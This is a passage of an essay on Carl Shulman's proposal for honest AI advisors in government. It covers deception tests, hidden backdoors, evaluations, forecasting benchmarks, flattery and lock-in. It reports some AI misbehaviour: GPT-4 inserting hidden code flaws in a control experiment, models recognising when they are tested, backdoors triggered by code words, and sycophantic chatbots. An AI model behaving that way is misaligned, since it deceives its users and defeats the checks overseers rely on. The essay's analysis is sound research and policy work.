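Shulman also proposed a short set of reasoning rules that make deception fail. He took his examples from science. Researchers can announce their hypothesis before they see the data. Some journals accept a study based on its plan and commit to publishing the results whatever they are, and Shulman said such studies hold up about as well as they should. Some fields have also replaced a 1-in-20 standard for a chance result with 1 in 20 million. A researcher who tests a million false hypotheses should expect 50,000 apparent discoveries under the old standard and 0.05 under the new one. For politics, he suggested asking whether the advisor would reason the same way if the parties' interests were reversed.

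The rules have to be few and simple, or someone could hide the desired answers in them. To test them, researchers would train a model to deceive while following the rules and see whether it succeeds. Shulman cited an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 insert hidden flaws into computer code and used other procedures to try to stop it. The procedures helped but were not perfect. Rules that passed such tests would still need to produce good answers, so he would also try them on old questions, such as whether a model limited to what people knew in 1900 could have anticipated quantum mechanics.

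A test of this kind covers only the deceivers that researchers manage to build. Training against a grader can also cause problems, because an advisor that learns the rules from a panel of graders may just learn to satisfy the panel, which is the same as honesty only if the panel can't be fooled. Researchers could check for this by leading the advisor to believe that its graders and its users want different answers, then seeing whether it sides with the graders more often as training continues.

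Shulman thought a weaker model might be able to get the truth out of a stronger one by cross-examining it. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it. For example, a simple program can verify a mathematical proof it could never have discovered. So a country with second-rate AI could ask a rival's better system for evidence, look for contradictions and demand that it commit to predictions. The country would learn less than it would from an advisor it fully trusted, but it might get answers to some critical questions. Policy advice is harder to check than a proof, because an argument can be valid at every step and still leave out a crucial fact.

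Cross-examination also requires evidence that users can check. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that even an accurate system can fail to give users adequate reason to rely on a particular answer. Users need to see the limits of its competence and be able to inspect and contest the basis for its answers. A citation is not enough if they can't tell whether the source supports the claim. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's fact-checks linked to or named a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

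### Backdoors

An advisor could pass every test and still contain a backdoor, a hidden disposition to behave differently when it receives a secret signal. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find one. If one random question in a billion would contain the signal, a million random questions have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Shulman compared this to a government buying Windows. The government's experts can look for flaws and may find some, but they can't show that they have found them all.

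Wiblin suggested that two rivals could both inspect the training data and repeat the training to confirm that it produces the same model. Shulman thought this too optimistic, since people have managed to hide vulnerabilities in software whose source code anyone could read. Full records would still help, because they give a saboteur more chances to make a mistake. Shulman also mentioned extra training that might stop a hidden disposition from controlling the model, and majority votes among several models. Voting works only if the same saboteur hasn't compromised most of the models, so it depends on their independence, as agreement does. In 2024 he thought nobody could be sure of the loyalties of a model from another company or country, and he urged governments to fund research on the problem. Governments have their own reasons to do so, since no army wants AI systems that a contractor could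 take over with a code word.

### Watchdogs and government buyers

Shulman said that small outside groups can't match the resources of AI companies but have the advantage of independence. In 2024 he thought nobody was testing models for honesty in a good, systematic way. More groups now test chatbots, at least for accuracy:

- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put ten false claims from the news to 11 leading chatbots in January, and they repeated such claims more than 28% of the time.
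- Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported better results in August, when chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia.
- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from a think tank that studies disinformation, found that GPT-5.5 answered 89% of questions about voting accurately and completely. Grok 4.3 managed 66%.
- Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, puts claims to several models just before it publishes its own verdicts, so they can't simply repeat its article.

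These tests show whether a model gets settled facts right, but not whether a wrong answer was an honest mistake. To check that, Ren and colleagues compared models' answers under pressure with their answers when asked neutrally. Tests are also less informative if the model can recognise them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. A watchdog would have to make its tests look like ordinary use, or it may measure only how the advisor behaves when it recognises a test.

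Companies would have a stronger incentive to do well if sales depended on it. Shulman suggested that governments might require an AI system to pass such tests before they use it, and the United States has since adopted a version of this. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on ideological bias in the AI models that federal agencies buy. The White House budget office (OMB) followed in December with the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies (GovExec, 2025), and in May the Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff in a letter.

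As written, the truthfulness principle is close to what Shulman wanted, but it will be hard to enforce. Agencies must get enough information from a vendor to judge whether a model complies. But according to ExecutiveGov, the memo tells them to avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights, which an outside team would need to examine the model's internal workings. The neutrality principle only forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, so it doesn't cover a slant that a model picks up from its training data, as Grok may have done. The administration is also an interested party. It wrote the order in response to complaints about "woke" AI, and it decides what counts as ideological dogma. That leaves the judgement to one political side, which falls short of the standard of Shulman's election commissions.

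### Drift and lock-in

Any company can say that its AI is truthful. Ben Goldhaber calls this "truth-washing". In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, he worries that many groups will have reasons to make the claim and that the public won't be able to tell which claims are true. He adds that an advisor loses its value once someone decides its conclusion in advance, even for a good cause.

A tool can also mislead people without anyone intending it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens when AI systems do most of the building of such tools, and it names two main dangers. The first is that tools drift away from the truth on questions with no known correct answer to score them against. Developers can score a forecast once the event has happened, but they can't score a clarification of a hard concept that way. They may instead reward whatever people find satisfying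 and end up with a tool that is very good at persuasion. Using AI systems as judges leaves the same problem with the judges, whose own subtle errors may grow from one generation to the next.

The second danger is trust lock-in, in which a tool keeps trust that it won early but doesn't deserve. People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that others have adopted. A mediocre advisor that arrives first could also recommend itself and disparage its competitors. Forethought thinks holding back wouldn't help, because some tool will be first anyway, and its developers might worry less about the problem. It would rather have open systems that outsiders can audit, and public evaluations by organisations with less money but better incentives than the large developers.

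X may be an early example of how outside checks can weaken. Its Community Notes programme lets users write and rate corrections to posts. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that the researchers Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared participation after Grok's launch with the trend of the previous three months, and found that requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings had all fallen. The launch may not have caused all of the decline, but if people ask Grok instead of writing notes, there will be fewer human judgements to check Grok against.

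## Whether the answers can be known, and whether leaders and voters would act on them

An honest advisor would achieve little if nobody could know the answers or nobody acted on them. Wiblin raised both problems in the 80,000 Hours interview. He suggested that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that no one can run, and that people have often believed absurd things despite good evidence.

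### Can anyone forecast politics well?

Shulman replied that some people forecast better than others, and that nobody could keep such an advantage for long if political events were pure chance. He added that people understand disease and the economy better than they did 200 years ago, and that AI will put vastly more effort into such questions. Lasting differences between forecasters show that skill exists, but the best forecasters may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted.

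He also described how developers might train a better forecaster. They could take a model whose training data stop in 2021, have it predict the events of 2022, and reward accurate predictions. Developers can check the predictions against what happened, and the events of 2022 count as held-out data because they aren't in the model's original training data.

Forecasting models can be trained and tested on only one history. Suppose developers take a model that knows nothing after 2002 and correct its forecast of the 2008 recession. The correction also reveals much about unemployment and health in the following years, so questions about those no longer test whether the model can forecast. Predicting what happens to a million individual workers gives more separate lessons, but a recession affects many of them at once, so the forecasting errors are correlated. If any two errors have a correlation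 of r, then n forecasts measure average accuracy about as well as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million forecasts are equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

Shulman contrasted economics with Go, where a program can learn from millions of separate games. An economist would need billions of planets to learn the same way. He therefore expected AI to learn reasoning from tasks that give plenty of feedback, and developers to use the few big historical events mainly to check that the skill carries over to them.

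In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people who work in teams with simple software. They think that chance makes much forecasting error unavoidable and that trained people are already close to the minimum possible error.

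The evidence at the time supported them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The table shows the results reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bots' score per question | Statistically significant? |
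|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one 93.5% of the time. Human professionals still took the top four individual places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

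In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

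Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better when they discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices that the benchmark showed them. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices.

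The complaint about prices is the most important one for government, since most policy questions have no market price to copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices available to them. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, including the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. ForecastBench also ran its own baseline models with and without prices. They scored 51.5 without prices, on a scale where always answering "50%" scores 50, and 68.1 with them. Simply repeating the price would have scored 70.93. These are plain models rather than the best forecasting systems, but a minister should want to know how an advisor performs when no market price is available.

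The Metaculus contests avoid some of Good Judgment's objections because they use current forecasts from a human team. In July Good Judgment could still quote Metaculus saying that its professionals had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". But Metaculus titled its September report on the spring contest *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds as they worded it, since bots have caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. The bots did not improve significantly between spring and summer, which could mean that they have reached a ceiling or just that progress was slow for one season. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things but has found no decisive argument against this prediction. In his July 2026 post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he expects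 the next two years to settle it.

Today's AI forecasters lend Shulman's argument some support even if they never improve. Alexander asked one from the company FutureSearch whether Americans' rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know for years which forecast was right, but a human team might have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. A junior official could afford to ask about every clause of a bill if each forecast cost $8.

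### Forecasts and the effects of policies

Most forecasting contest questions resolve within months. Metaculus's spring contest, for example, had 297 questions about events between January and May. Contest questions are also about what will happen, whereas a minister needs to know what would happen under each of several policies, only one of which the government will try.

Alexander gives an example of how an accurate forecast can be bad advice. Suppose the Democrats ask an AI forecaster for their chance of winning the presidency if they nominate Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Gavin Newsom. The forecaster might give her 90% and him 50%, on the assumption that the party would choose a socialist only during an economic crisis, when voters would be turning against the Republicans anyway. Both numbers could be correct even if Newsom would do better than Ocasio-Cortez under the same conditions, and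 a party that acted on them would then pick the weaker candidate.

FutureSearch added a way to ask the causal question after Alexander sent it a draft of his essay, but nobody can score the answer about the candidate who wasn't nominated. Governments can't run wars or treaties by lottery, or in some districts before others. Researchers could test an advisor on policies that are introduced in those ways, because those left out show roughly what would have happened otherwise.

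Performance on long-range questions is also hard to judge. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He wants such a treaty and didn't give up on it, because he thinks these systems haven't shown they can answer this kind of question. He may be right, but anyone could give the same reason for dismissing a forecast they dislike.

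Some of the pandemic decisions depended on questions much like those in the contests, such as how fast infections were growing or whether a factory would deliver on time. The effect of a year of school closures on a child's later life is a very different kind of question. Even on the short-range questions, a probability alone is seldom enough. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, points out that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and thinks AI's ability to answer follow-up questions could make forecasts much more useful.

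### Whether anyone would listen

Shulman answers the second problem by arguing that only a few people need to follow the advice. A president only has to trust an advisor that his own allies have checked, and 5% of voters could swing an election if they followed the advice. He also thinks reliable methods tend to be adopted eventually. Science spread despite powerful people who didn't want to know its results, because everyone could see that it worked.

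Alexander is more pessimistic. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, so he doubts that adding one more expert to the opposition would change much. Every day he sees clever people in the technology industry post claims that a chatbot would quickly correct, sometimes one they are building themselves. His limited hope is for the long run. Experts' bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s damaged trust in expertise, and years of good calls by AI might slowly restore it. He also noticed that he had rejected the AI forecasters the first time they really challenged his worldview.

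An official who did the same would be in a more awkward position, because everyone could see that he had gone against HonestGPT. Shulman counts on that exposure to discourage foolish decisions, but it also discourages justified dissent, because an official who defied a forecast for good reasons would take all the blame if he turned out to be wrong, without the excuse he would have had for following a bad forecast.

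Some leaders already consult chatbots. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used ChatGPT and a French competitor for a second opinion. That is very different from relying on an audited advisor, and it doesn't show that the chatbots' answers changed any of his decisions.

The philosopher Dan Williams is more hopeful about the public. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his view that chatbots are "a technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts after social media moved it away. According to Hvylya, Williams thinks social media helped populists less through fake news than by showing voters how many people shared views that elites rejected.

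In *Pro-social media*, Matthews suggests how this might work. A social media feed gives each user a different picture of the world, while a chatbot gives nearly everyone the same answer until they tell it about themselves. He compares chatbots to American network news in the mid-1960s, when nine in ten televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts. The networks gave Americans a shared view of events, but it was narrow and sometimes wrong. In 1961 the head of CBS fired a journalist for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation.

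There is still little evidence that chatbots have this effect on opinion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* article by John Burn-Murdoch that supports the idea with data from a large survey of American voters. It is hard to tell from a survey whether chatbots changed people's views or people who already held those views were more likely to use them. Language Log also cites reports of "AI psychosis" as evidence against the idea.

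The economist Lionel Page expects AI to weaken experts' authority. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) recalls Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and answered critics by reminding them that he was a doctor. Page and Williams could both be right, since chatbots may bring people closer to what most experts think while making it harder for any one expert to insist on being believed. That would suit Shulman, who wants people to follow evidence whoever presents it.

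### An opposition with its own advisor

Good advice also helps people who want the government to fail. Wiblin asked whether the Democrats, who were wary of a rushed vaccine before the 2020 election, would have asked their own advisors how to delay it. Shulman answered that much of the public, including many activists, would find deliberate sabotage horrible. Sabotage works mainly when voters blame the wrong party. He mentioned accusations that Republicans in Congress blocked legislation under President Obama and then campaigned against the gridlock. If AI advisors told voters who was responsible, a party would lose votes by obstructing.

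A few attentive voters can decide a close election, but it would take more of them to make sabotage unprofitable for the opposition. Suppose 5 voters in 100 follow an honest advisor and would otherwise split evenly. If the advisor exposes the sabotage and all five back the government, the opposition loses 2.5 votes. It still comes out ahead if the failure wins it three of the other 95.

The opposition's advisor would also look for ways to obstruct the government that look principled. A party that wants to delay a vaccine can call for longer safety trials, and some of its members will sincerely want them. An honest advisor could estimate how many deaths the delay would cause, but would find it much harder to establish the party's motive. Voters who already support the party may forgive it anyway. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI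 and democracy has focused too much on deliberation and should study enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. If people vote largely as members of lasting groups, telling them whom to blame will change fewer votes than Shulman hopes.

Officials inside the government have interests too. Shulman expects AI to supply a leader with all the capable staff needed to push a policy through. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". As long as people run the agencies, some of them will have reasons to delay a policy, and they can ask AI how to do it.

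### Choosing to be flattered

Shulman has also warned of value lock-in, in which people fix their beliefs and values so firmly that evidence and reflection can no longer change them. He doesn't expect people to do this knowingly, and he pointed out that even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, "truth". But people like news that confirms what they think.

In Shulman's example, a believer asks an AI assistant to help him keep his faith. He makes an exception for religion, holding that his own is right whatever honest AI says. The assistant then chooses his news and gives him social support. It reasons normally about whether a tap will work, but not about God. One of its first steps might be to stop him from thinking about how he set it up. Later, technology that acts directly on the brain might make his commitment permanent.

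AI would also make false ideas easier to defend. Few scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, so creationists now struggle to produce convincing material. With unlimited AI labour, even a tiny sect could have a large collection of polished arguments.

A government could impose the same thing on everyone. Shulman imagines a ruling party that promotes officials by a loyalty score and uses AI to raise the scores. People who truly believe the party line would score highest, so the party might end up with leaders who had lost touch with reality. A better loyalty test would have stopped Mikhail Gorbachev, who reached the top of the Soviet system even though he thought much of it was terrible.

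Commercial chatbots already show a mild version of the problem, even when nobody asks for it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. Alexander complains that chatbots sometimes work out a user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeat it back. Matthews's main doubt about his own theory also concerns flattery, since a chatbot that supports each user's delusions pushes people apart. He thinks this happens to a minority of users, after they have given the chatbot a lot of context, and that companies are correcting it because they fear having to pay damages, but he isn't sure.

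If AI advisors flatter users more after long use, leaders are especially at risk. After years of daily use, a president's personal AI advisor would have information about his opinions, enemies and moods. It might answer him less honestly than a public chatbot would answer a voter who asks a single question.

Wiblin took comfort in the thought that most people aren't true believers and would find it creepy to shut out contrary evidence. Shulman shared some of that hope. Asked what could prevent the darker outcomes, he first joked that he had nothing, then suggested studying how these delusions develop and explaining it to authoritarian leaders, who might not want to be taken in by their own propaganda. Companies in freer countries could also refuse to provide models for such propaganda, for example to North Korea. But explaining the danger works only on rulers who want the truth, and they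 could keep an honest advisor for themselves while giving everyone else a loyal one. Shulman acknowledged that refusing to provide models fails once a government can download a powerful open model.

### Who decides

Even excellent AI advice raises the question of who is governing. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies disagreed publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. According to Newsweek, he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs a society from one that completes a task, such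 as driving a car.

Shulman's proposal is permissible under all these positions, because his advisors only inform people. But the distinction between advising and deciding can weaken in practice, because a minister who would be ruined by ignoring HonestGPT has no real choice but to follow its advice.

An advisor can also make a value judgment for the people it advises when it recommends an action. Grundmann, in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, argues that scientists' facts "do not imply specific actions". If a minister asks what to do about a flood-prone town and the advisor replies "move it", the advisor has already weighed money against people's attachment to their homes. Alexander suggests an approach for elections that avoids this, in which an AI asked how to vote should describe what the country might look like under each candidate and then help the user work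 out which future is better.

Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, which would gather facts and explain them to citizens and officials. Lippmann wanted to put the public "in its place". Shulman would give voters the same advisor as their leaders, so they could question a minister's decision as well as understand it.

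The power of whoever builds the advisor remains a problem. After Kristersson described his use of ChatGPT, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. Prime ministers have always taken advice from unelected people such as civil servants, but a Swedish government can replace its civil servants and a Swedish court can question them, whereas a foreign company can change its chatbot overnight without telling the government.
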